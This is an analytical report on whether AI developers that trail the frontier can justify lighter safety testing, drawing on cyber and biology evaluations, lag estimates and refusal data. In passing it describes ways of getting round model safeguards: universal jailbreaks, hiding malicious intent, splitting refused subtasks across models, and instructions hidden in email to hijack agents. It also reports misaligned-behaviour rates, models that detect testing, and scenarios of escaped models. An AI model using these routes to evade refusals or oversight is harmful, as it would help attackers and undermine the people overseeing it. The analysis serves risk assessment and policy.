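| Amazon | Not checked | Not checked | LabIndex: Nova 2 Pro at 36 on an older index whose leaders had reached 50 |
| Meta | None found | High for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards; moderate for cyber; moderate or lower for loss of control (Muse Spark) | Artificial Analysis: 50 or below, leader at 58 (Muse Wonder) |
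| DeepSeek | 3 to 6 months behind (V4) | None found (V4) | CAISI: about 8 months behind |
| Moonshot | Trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall (Kimi K3) | Not checked | UK AISI and CAISI: well behind the leaders in cyber skills |
| Z.ai | None found | No risk assessment results found; 43.2% on CyberGym as a measure of skill (GLM-5) | UK AISI and CAISI: behind Kimi K3 in cyber skills (GLM-5.2) |

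No developer in the table meets the standard for claiming that its models trail the frontier. DeepSeek and Moonshot say that they trail, but only in general terms. xAI doesn't claim to trail. In a post on biosecurity, it describes its models as "frontier-scale intelligence", which would make it awkward for xAI to ask for lighter tests on the grounds that its models trail.

Meta's row is the strongest evidence against the first premise. Muse Spark trailed the leaders on general measures, but after testing it, Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack. Meta then added safeguards and judged the remaining risk moderate or lower. If Meta had tested lightly because its model trailed the frontier, it might not have known that the safeguards were needed.

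Mougan and colleagues treat CyberGym as a dangerous capability test, but Z.ai published GLM-5's CyberGym score to show how good the model was. A company can therefore already have evidence about how dangerous its model is without using it to decide on safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute warns that the index often can't distinguish a company that tests badly from one that says little about its tests. The index's evidence also dates quickly. The xAI entry is based on Grok 4.1, although xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), with assessments of weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, came out nearly two months before the cutoff for evidence. Several of the other companies have since released newer models, such as Mistral Large 4, so their entries may be out of date.

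Gaps in the leaders' testing make the standard harder to meet, because a trailing developer may not find a comparison model that has been through every part of full testing. As far as the Institute could establish, none of the nine companies had an independent expert review its safety evaluations. None reported a human trial of the specific model under review, although Anthropic had run such trials on an earlier Claude model and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had been used in a laboratory trial.

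### Tests by outsiders

If developers don't publish these results, perhaps others can produce them. The assessments of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 show that government institutes can measure at least one risk area quickly and well. The institutes had advantages that most outsiders lack, including access to American models with the safeguards switched off.

Most outsiders can use a closed model only as a customer would. Euronews (2025) reported that outside testers, using Amazon's cloud service and Mistral's own, found two Mistral models 18 to 40 times more likely than other models to produce dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is useful evidence about Mistral's safeguards, and so about accessible capability. But the tests measured how often the models answered, and a model that answers every question may still give answers too poor to help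 anyone build a weapon.

Filters can distort results in the other direction. Anzen Research, which audited Kimi K3 after its release and published all the audit's logs, cautions that some of its own refusal and knowledge results partly reflect the hosting company's filters. Some of the audit's other measurements changed several-fold between two configurations. The model also almost always recognised that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

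Open weights remove some of these obstacles. Anyone with the hardware can run the model without the host's filters, retrain it to stop refusing and give it better tools, as a determined attacker would. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on cloud chips it chose itself. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes even at one byte each, so few universities or small non-profits could retrain it. CAISI also used DeepSeek's recommended settings, which are fair for comparing capabilities, but an attacker who put in more effort might get more out of the model.

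Access before release makes a large difference to outside testers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given an outside tester two to three weeks of continuous access, with higher usage limits than customers get and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give testers the version with the fewest safeguards and, where needed, access to the model's internal workings and details of its training data. Outsiders who test a closed model after release usually get none of this. If the model is open, they get its internal workings but not the training data, which might have helped them decide where to look for an unusual strength.

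Outside testers have less control over timing than over the other limits on their work. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on K3 a week after it became available to users and four days before Moonshot released the weights. If the results had been worse, there would have been almost no time to act. A developer could solve much of this problem with little effort by giving a few testers early access to a version without refusals. xAI has promised more outside evaluations and broader tests before release, but it has not committed to a specific number.

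Outsiders can therefore fill part of the gap, mostly in cyber skills, where good public benchmarks exist and a computer can check whether an attack worked. Biology is harder because the most informative tests need laboratories, volunteers and experts, and the details of a worrying result may be too dangerous to publish.

### When no results exist

A developer without results might still argue that nobody has found its model to be dangerous. That would also be true of a dangerous model that nobody had examined, so the strength of the argument depends on how likely someone would have been to find the model's dangers if it had any.

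Suppose that 10% of models of a certain kind are dangerous, that full tests detect 90% of the dangerous ones and light tests detect 30%, and that neither raises false alarms. If a model passes full tests, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to 0.1 × 0.1/(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 1%. If it passes light tests, the chance falls to about 7%. If no one tests it, the chance stays at 10%, however many months pass without bad news. If companies publish reassuring results faster than worrying ones, the estimate for a model with no published results should be above 10%.

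Even published tests may not support the conclusion that a company draws from them. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a company can show either that its system lacks dangerous capabilities or that the system is safe despite having them. The post argues that companies had claimed their systems lacked dangerous biological capabilities without evaluation reports to support the claim. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all later said that their most powerful models might have such capabilities.

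xAI's Grok 4 shows what missing results can conceal. The company released the model in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had run dangerous capability tests, but the same article in Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details of the results. Outsiders had no published evidence at that point that Grok 4 was dangerous. The following month, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) described expert-level biology abilities that "significantly exceed human expert baselines" and named them as the area of highest concern.

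## How long a lag lasts

When a developer shows that its model trails the frontier, the result holds only for the date of the comparison. The case for light testing also requires the model to stay behind for as long as people use it. Even a permanent lag may not be enough, because the developer can still reach every dangerous level of capability a few months after the leaders do. How much a lag protects the public depends on how many months behind the developer is.

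Nearly all measurements of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight models come from the stronger trailing developers, such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, so a weaker developer's lag is probably longer than the published figures.

### The lag in cyber skills

The most detailed measurement of a lag in a dangerous skill is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AISI published in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. A data analyst might manage the easiest 18, while the hardest eight usually require at least ten years of security experience. AISI also ran each model about ten times through The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack it later used to test Kimi K3.

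GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the narrow tasks, and both were four months older. In the simulation it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but in the simulation it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was itself below the cyber frontier.

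AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro's result in the simulation suggests a lag of more than 7 months, so the 4-to-7-month range fits GLM-5.2 better.

AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than narrow tasks. A model that stalls may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may be unable to sustain a long plan, and the results don't show which. GLM-5.2, for example, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

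### Why the estimates differ

Other estimates range from three to eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its findings, gives an average general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months since January 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) estimates the lag in general and cyber skills separately. Two sources cover GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cyber index, and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives the US government's estimate.

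| Source | Skills | Trailing model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Best open-weight models, on average | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best open-weight models, on average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months (level with GPT-5.2) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months (level with Claude Opus 4.6) |
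| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| US government, in The Straits Times | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it about two months behind at most. But on PortBench, whose tasks are not public, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 60% for Opus 4.6, which is older than Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

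The estimated lag also depends on the date of the comparison. A developer's lag grows by a month every month until it releases a new model. If it releases a model every six months, and each is four months behind at release, the developer is almost ten months behind just before the next release. A lag estimated at a launch will therefore be shorter than the average lag over the year.

Another reason is that the frontier moves in jumps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines a model's lag as the time between its release and the earliest date on which any closed model scored the same or higher. By this definition, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index. But suppose the best closed model scores 100 until January, when a new one scores 110. An open-weight model that scores 101 in May counts as four months behind, because no closed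 model scored 101 or more before January. If the danger level is 108, the new closed model also reached it in January, but the open-weight model is still well short of it in May.

This may explain an oddity in Epoch AI's figures. Its four-month lag corresponds to an average gap of 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight months to make that advance, and at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months. Four months may therefore be too short an estimate of how long a typical open-weight developer needs to make the same progress.

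The lag also seems to depend on the stage of an attack, and it may already be close to zero for finding flaws. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. In November, the security firm A Security tested seven models on web applications with 14 planted flaws each, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. It beat the best of them by only one flaw in 14, and the test included no Anthropic model. Still, nobody could have predicted this result from the Artificial Analysis index, where DeepSeek's model was 26 points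 behind the leader in October.

The shorter estimates are safer for deciding when to test. A developer that assumes a lag of four months when the actual lag is seven will test three months too early and waste some money, whereas overestimating the lag could leave a dangerous model untested.

### When trailing models reach a danger level

The lag can be used to estimate when trailing models will reach a dangerous level of capability that frontier models have already reached. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026. Based on AISI's estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag, an open-weight model should have done the same between August and November.

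It happened slightly sooner. Kimi K3 completed the simulation in one of ten attempts, in tests that UK AISI and CAISI published on 23 July, and Moonshot has since released the weights, as TechInformed reports. The lag was therefore between three and four months. But the best closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. If the danger level is set at succeeding most of the time, K3 had not reached it.

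The date of a rare success also depends on luck. If K3's true success rate is 10%, there was a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten attempts would fail. The model would have been just as dangerous, but the prediction would have seemed to hold for at least another month.

Scores on ExploitBench, the test of turning known Chrome flaws into attacks, give a second check. A model's score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches, averaged over 41 flaws. The business news site KrASIA reports Z.ai's own figure for GLM-5.3, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average for the leading American models.

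| Model | Date | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 41% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 21% or 24% | CAISI; UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Leading American models | July 2026 | 76% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 54% | Z.ai |

The two scores for GLM-5.2 show that the set-up can change a result by a few points. Even allowing for that, GLM-5.3 came close in August to Mythos Preview's April score, which again suggests a lag of about four months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Anthropic's own tests. In those tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to The Straits Times.

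Z.ai has a reason to publish high scores, and Anthropic has a reason to stress the dangers of a competitor's model, so both may exaggerate how close GLM-5.3 came. The government's estimate of a four-month lag supports their claims, but Barry's estimate of six to seven months does not.

A trailing model released today is roughly as capable as frontier models were one lag ago, and the leading developers have probably tested a model of similar capability in full. The trailing developer can use their results as a first guess about its own model, but not as a substitute for testing it.

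The model for Z.ai to look up in August 2026 was Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged the model's cyber skills dangerous enough to limit access to trusted defenders. Z.ai could therefore have known in April that a model it might release within months would need thorough cyber testing. It did delay GLM-5.3 by two weeks for more safety tests.

A short lag also leaves little time to prepare. If a company needs three months to get ready for full testing and its lag is four months, it has one month to start preparing after a leader reports a dangerous result.

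### What speeds up catching up

Trailing developers can train on a stronger model's outputs, a method known as distillation. They send the stronger model many questions and tasks, save the answers and the steps that led to them, and train their own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than discovering by trial and error how to make a model solve those tasks.

It is unclear how much trailing developers rely on distillation, and the two accusations below are unproven. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked for comment.

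If they are right, distillation could shorten the lag more in some skills than in others. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a developer that copied Claude's answers would get plenty of good code but few good exploits. The Decoder suggests this as one explanation for K3's weak cyber results. If so, the leading developers' safeguards slow the spread of dangerous skills as well as preventing direct misuse.

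GLM-5.3 makes it doubtful that such a barrier lasts. Its ExploitBench score more than doubled in about two months, although Z.ai kept the same base model and changed only the later training. According to KrASIA, Z.ai did not train it as a dedicated cybersecurity model and describes the skill as "emergent". Its exploit score rose by 30 points, while its score on Agents' Last Exam, a broader test, rose by less than five. A developer that used the broader test to decide whether to retest for cyberattack capabilities would have seen little reason to. A legal trigger based on training compute might also miss such a change if the later training was small compared with the original run.

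Published work helps developers who are further behind. Moonshot published a technical report and released K3's weights under a licence that lets others modify and redistribute the model, with extra conditions for some large commercial users. A company whose own models are two years behind could download K3, train it further and publish the result, cutting its lag to a few months almost at once. A developer's past models are a poor guide to how capable its next one will be if it can build on another developer's model.

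The hardware requirements fall as well. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year. A person with a gaming computer can therefore also run a model that matches a given frontier model, though later than Z.ai can.

Finally, people get better at using a model after its release. A Security ran every model inside its own system of four cooperating agents, and such a system can get more out of a weak model than a plain chat window would. Attackers can also make more attempts with a cheaper model. AISI put the cost of one full run of its simulation at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the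 71 would succeed is 1 − 0.99⁷¹, or 51%.

That calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Retrying doesn't help a model that always stalls at the same step, and on a real network the failed attempts could alert the defenders. Cheap attempts are a bigger advantage for tasks that attackers can practise on their own computers, such as building an exploit. One second-hand result is consistent with this. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks in two simulated network attacks by the testing company Vals, against 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

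### Whether the gap is widening

Measurements so far show no clear trend in the lag, though some people expect the leaders to pull away, which would make a trailing developer's position safer over time. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from about three months to four, while AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber skills fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. Over a longer period, the lag has clearly shortened. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and a capable open-weight equivalent, DeepSeek-R1, followed in four months, though it did not fully catch up.

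People who disagree about this may be measuring different things, some the lag in time and others the gap in capability. If capability rises 14 points a year, a six-month lag is a gap of 7 points. If the pace doubles and the lag stays the same, the gap doubles to 14 points. The leaders would then be further ahead in capability, but trailing developers would still reach each new capability six months after them.

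GLM-5.3's results fit this pattern. Its exploit score was about four months behind Mythos Preview's, but 22 points below the average of the leading American models in July. In tests by the security firm Irregular, reported by The Straits Times, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. A wide gap matters to whether a weaker model adds anything to what attackers can already get, but it does not delay the date on which the weaker model becomes dangerous.

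The best reason to expect a longer lag is the use of AI systems to do AI research. Leading companies can use their strongest models to speed up their own work, and if they keep those models to themselves, others can neither use them nor train on their outputs. Suppose that leaders and followers each gain one point a month on some index, with the leaders at 100 in January and the followers at 94. If the leaders then double their pace, by July they will be at 112 and the followers at 100. The followers will need another twelve months to reach 112, so the lag will have grown from six months to twelve.

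But the followers still reached 100 in July, as they would have without the speed-up. If 100 is the level at which a model becomes dangerous, the leaders' speed-up did not change when the followers reached it. Faster research at the frontier gives extra time only for dangers that the leaders have not yet reached. Even then, it may not give the full twelve months, because the followers could learn from any better models the leaders released.

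In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in cyber skills that AISI had observed, which gave an early test of whether open-weight developers could keep up. AISI warned in July that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether those developers would match the two models. A month later, GLM-5.3 had matched much of the gain in building exploits, but there is less evidence that it had matched the gain in long attacks on whole networks.

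Secrecy makes the trend harder to read. If a company uses a model internally for months before anyone outside can test it, the true lag is longer than the measured one. The extra time doesn't give trailing developers more warning, because leaders usually publish their test results with the model, so trailing developers also learn of any danger later.

### Time for defenders

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a lag is valuable because society can use it to prepare. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she calls the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She doubts that governments can stop a given capability from spreading for long, because the cost of reaching it keeps falling, and she wants them to use the buffer to strengthen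 defences instead. AISI makes a similar point about cyberattacks and calls the lag preparation time.

Defenders can find many vulnerabilities in a few months, as shown by Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview. According to Fasano and colleagues, trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. Without the lag, attackers could have started looking for them at the same time.

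But after a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix and users have to install it. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working one-click attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Four months may be long enough to find thousands of flaws but much too short for every hospital or water company to update its systems. Defences against biological weapons, such as new vaccines, can take years.

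Toner's argument is about how society should prepare, so it does not settle how much a trailing developer should test, but it does depend on somebody testing. Defenders need full tests of frontier models to know when the buffer starts. They can learn when it ends only by testing trailing models for the same dangerous ability. A general index would not have shown when GLM-5.3 became able to build exploits. CAISI notes that Z.ai published no cyber test results for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so defenders had to rely on outsiders for them.

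The buffer therefore justifies delaying full tests, but only for the danger that has just appeared at the frontier. Suppose a leading developer finds in January that its new model can guide novices through a certain kind of attack, and the shortest credible lag is four months. A trailing developer planning a February release can reasonably run only a few simple tests for that ability, provided its model scores well below the danger level. A release in April would need full tests, because the four-month estimate could easily be a month too long. Kimi K3, for example, completed AISI's simulation before the predicted period had begun.

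## Whether a stronger model elsewhere makes a weaker one harmless

A weaker model that does whatever it is asked can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses, and leading developers put a lot of effort into making their models refuse harmful requests. So a developer a few months behind the frontier can't conclude that its model gives attackers nothing new just because a stronger one exists.

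### The help attackers can get

Suppose the best frontier model has a capability of 90, but its safeguards limit harmful users to 40. A trailing developer then releases a model with a capability of 75 and no safeguards. On the invented scale used earlier, there is one serious attack per decade at capability 40. Suppose also that there are 12 per decade at 75 and 20 at 90. The result of the added-risk formula depends heavily on what counts as existing help.

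| Existing help | Attacks per decade before release | After release | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the frontier model's capability (90) | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| What harmful users can get from it (40) | 1 | 12 | 11 |

A developer that looks only at capability rankings will use the first row and conclude that its model is harmless, but the second row applies if the frontier model's safeguards work.

Safeguards on frontier models often work only partly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Grok 4.5, from xAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, were both vulnerable to universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals on many topics. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of them. If the attackers behind 80% of the expected harm could jailbreak the frontier model, the trailing model would add nothing for them. It would still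 add 2.2 attacks per decade, a fifth of 11, through the remaining attackers. Weak safeguards at the frontier therefore support the third premise, but only until the leading developer fixes them.

### SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, compared Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 with two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in 2026. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind them on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks relevant to both ordinary research and weapons. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that the most capable models are not necessarily the ones that pose the most risk.

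In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 solved 39% of CTF-Archive, a set of difficult hacking challenges, while Opus 4.8 solved 48% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. CAISI ran the American models without their outer safeguards, such as filters, which ordinary customers cannot switch off. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 also solved three tasks that required it to exploit a system in several steps and change its approach when the first one failed.

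GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI sent it. It still refused most of them under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, it never refused, even though each task could run to 300 turns. Attackers would therefore mostly need to leave out their malicious purpose.

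GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models that CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. So there is good evidence that GLM-5.2 makes answers about dangerous biology easier to get, but much less evidence that those answers would help anyone build a weapon.

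### Refusals and success on the same tasks

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, measured ability and refusals together. They ran models on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges from professional competitions, allowing three attempts at each challenge and $2.10 per attempt. A refusal ended the attempt and counted as a failure, so the success rates come close to measuring accessible capability.

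| Model | Success rate | Attempts refused, of 117 | Cost per solved challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 | $1.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 | $1.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 | $1.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | $0.42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 117 | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 11 attempts and refused the other 106, so it never failed a challenge it tried. Sol may have refused the harder challenges, but its score is clearly a poor measure of its skill. An attacker who stopped at the first refusal would have got about nine times as many solutions from DeepSeek's model. A more patient attacker might have reworded the request and got more solutions from Sol.

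GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that a stronger model can make a weaker one harmless. It solved more challenges than DeepSeek's model, at a lower cost, and rarely refused. For anyone with access to GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash added little on these tasks. But competition puzzles are less harmful than real attacks, and OpenAI has less reason to block them. The third premise can therefore hold for a particular kind of task, though the stronger model may be an older one that its developer guards less closely.

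That makes the premise fragile. If OpenAI tightened GPT-5.5's safeguards or withdrew it, DeepSeek V4 Flash would become the most helpful model in the table even though it had not changed. Access to leading models can end suddenly. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government limited Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. A trailing developer that had planned light tests because people could already use Fable 5 would have lost that justification the day before release.

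A model that refuses nothing helps defenders too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

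Kassianik and colleagues also tested the models on defence, using 31 questions about security incidents at a fictional company. Claude Fable 5, which had refused to carry out any attack, scored 88% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91%. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 73%, lower than every closed model tested. On these two tests, the leading models' safeguards hindered attackers much more than defenders, while DeepSeek's model was relatively more useful for attack. The defence questions are old and public, and some models could answer many of them without looking at the evidence, so the exact scores are less reliable than the pattern of refusals.

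### Three conditions for misuse

Williams and colleagues set out three conditions under which a company could lower its safeguards to a competitor's level without increasing misuse, assuming the two models are equally capable. Harmful users would have to know about the competitor's risky model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The same conditions apply to a weaker model, because a stronger one elsewhere makes it redundant only if harmful users would use the stronger one instead.

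An attacker who doesn't know which model is most dangerous may use a famous one. A trailing developer with a popular app could therefore attract attackers who would do better with another model. In cybersecurity, news of a capable model spreads quickly. Axios reported on GLM-5.2's hacking skills nine days after its release, and Z.ai itself warned about GLM-5.3's skill at exploiting flaws and published the model's scores. Attackers who follow the field could easily have learned about both models, but this doesn't show how many did, or whether someone planning a biological attack would know which model to choose.

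Publishing test results makes this condition more likely to hold, which is a problem for supporters of full testing. A report that a model is unusually good at building exploits alerts attackers as well as defenders. Developers can reduce this problem by sharing the most sensitive results only with governments and trusted testers. Skipping the tests would also keep this information from attackers, but the developer wouldn't have it either.

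Moving from one chatbot to another usually takes minutes, but the models most useful for attacks are harder to access. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 for free.

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview. Only trusted defenders could use Mythos Preview, so criminals could not have used it instead, and its existence did not make GLM-5.3 safer. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic argues access matters as well as capability.

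Attackers may also choose a weaker model because it is cheaper. Axios reported that GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. In another of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of work by the model. An attacker who wants to hit many targets may care more about that price than about a stronger model's higher success rate.

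An attacker can split a job between models, giving each part to one that will do it. A strong model might write the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a program, while a weaker one without safeguards writes the parts the strong one would refuse. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on this problem, *Adversaries can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*.

On Cybench, GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 77 of 117 attempts, refused 39 and failed one. If an attacker passed the 40 unsuccessful attempts to DeepSeek V4 Flash, and it succeeded at its usual rate of 86%, it would add about 35 solutions. The pair would then succeed roughly 95% of the time, compared with 66% for Terra alone and 86% for DeepSeek alone. The true figure would be lower if Terra tended to refuse the hardest challenges.

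A trailing model can add risk even if attackers can get more help overall from another model, as long as it can do something the other refuses to do. The added-risk formula misses this because it assumes that an attacker uses only the better of two sources. The trailing model's developer would learn more from testing it on the steps that leading models refuse than from comparing total scores.

### A developer that uses the argument

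The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how a developer can apply the third premise without skipping tests. It gives a model a cyber rating of "Limited" if the model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence and adds little to the threat beyond what "comparable open-weight models" already pose. A "Critical" rating requires the model to contribute decisively to severe harm that would have been impossible with "a released open model or a frontier model without robust mitigations".

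A well-protected frontier model doesn't count as existing help, so the developer can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a stronger one that refuses harmful requests. This is close to measuring accessible capability. The comparison with open-weight models is weaker because the baseline changes over time. But the report also includes cyber evaluations by Irregular, so the developer measured what its model could do before comparing it with others.

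The report takes the same marginal approach to loss of control and rates that risk as "Limited" too, partly because of how people will use and oversee the model. It makes sense to consider oversight, but comparing the model with others is much less useful here, because no attacker is choosing between models when harm happens by accident.

### Harms that grow with use

Williams and colleagues point out that accidents depend on how many people use a model. Their examples are chatbots that give bad health advice, assist a suicide attempt or worsen a user's mental health. A better chatbot elsewhere doesn't protect someone who gets dangerous advice from a mediocre one.

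In a hypothetical example, a leading company has 100 million users and one serious accident a year for every 10 million of them, or ten in total. A trailing company gains 50 million users and has four accidents a year per 10 million. If these users had never used a chatbot before, the trailing company adds 20 accidents a year. If they all came from the leading company, it adds 15, because the leader now has five fewer. If the trailing company were more careful than the leader and had only one accident per 20 million users, drawing the same 50 million users from the leader would reduce the total from ten to 7.5.

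This calculation depends on the number of users and how often the model harms them, not on how far the model lags behind the frontier. Weaker models can harm users more often. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misaligned behaviour in AI agents, found such behaviour in 12.5% of cases for GPT-5.4, 14.3% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and 18.5% for the smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano. The rate for the newer GPT-5.5 was 4.2%. These models all come from one company, so the pattern may not hold between companies. A trailing developer could train its model to behave better than a leader's, but it can't assume that a less capable model will behave better.

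Attackers can also turn someone else's AI agent against its user, for example by hiding instructions in an email that the agent reads. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American models. Stronger models elsewhere don't remove this risk, because every extra user of a vulnerable agent is another possible victim.

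### Models that escape control

The risk of losing control also adds up across models. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping their operators' control and causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. A trailing model is probably less able to escape, but it still adds almost all of its own risk to the total. If its chance is 0.2% and the frontier model's is 1%, the combined chance is about 1.2%. By contrast, a model that offers attackers a fifth of the help they already have may add nothing to the risk of misuse.

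Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models could also make one another more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code and strategies. This idea is speculative and applies more to models that can keep running without their operators than to a weak chatbot.

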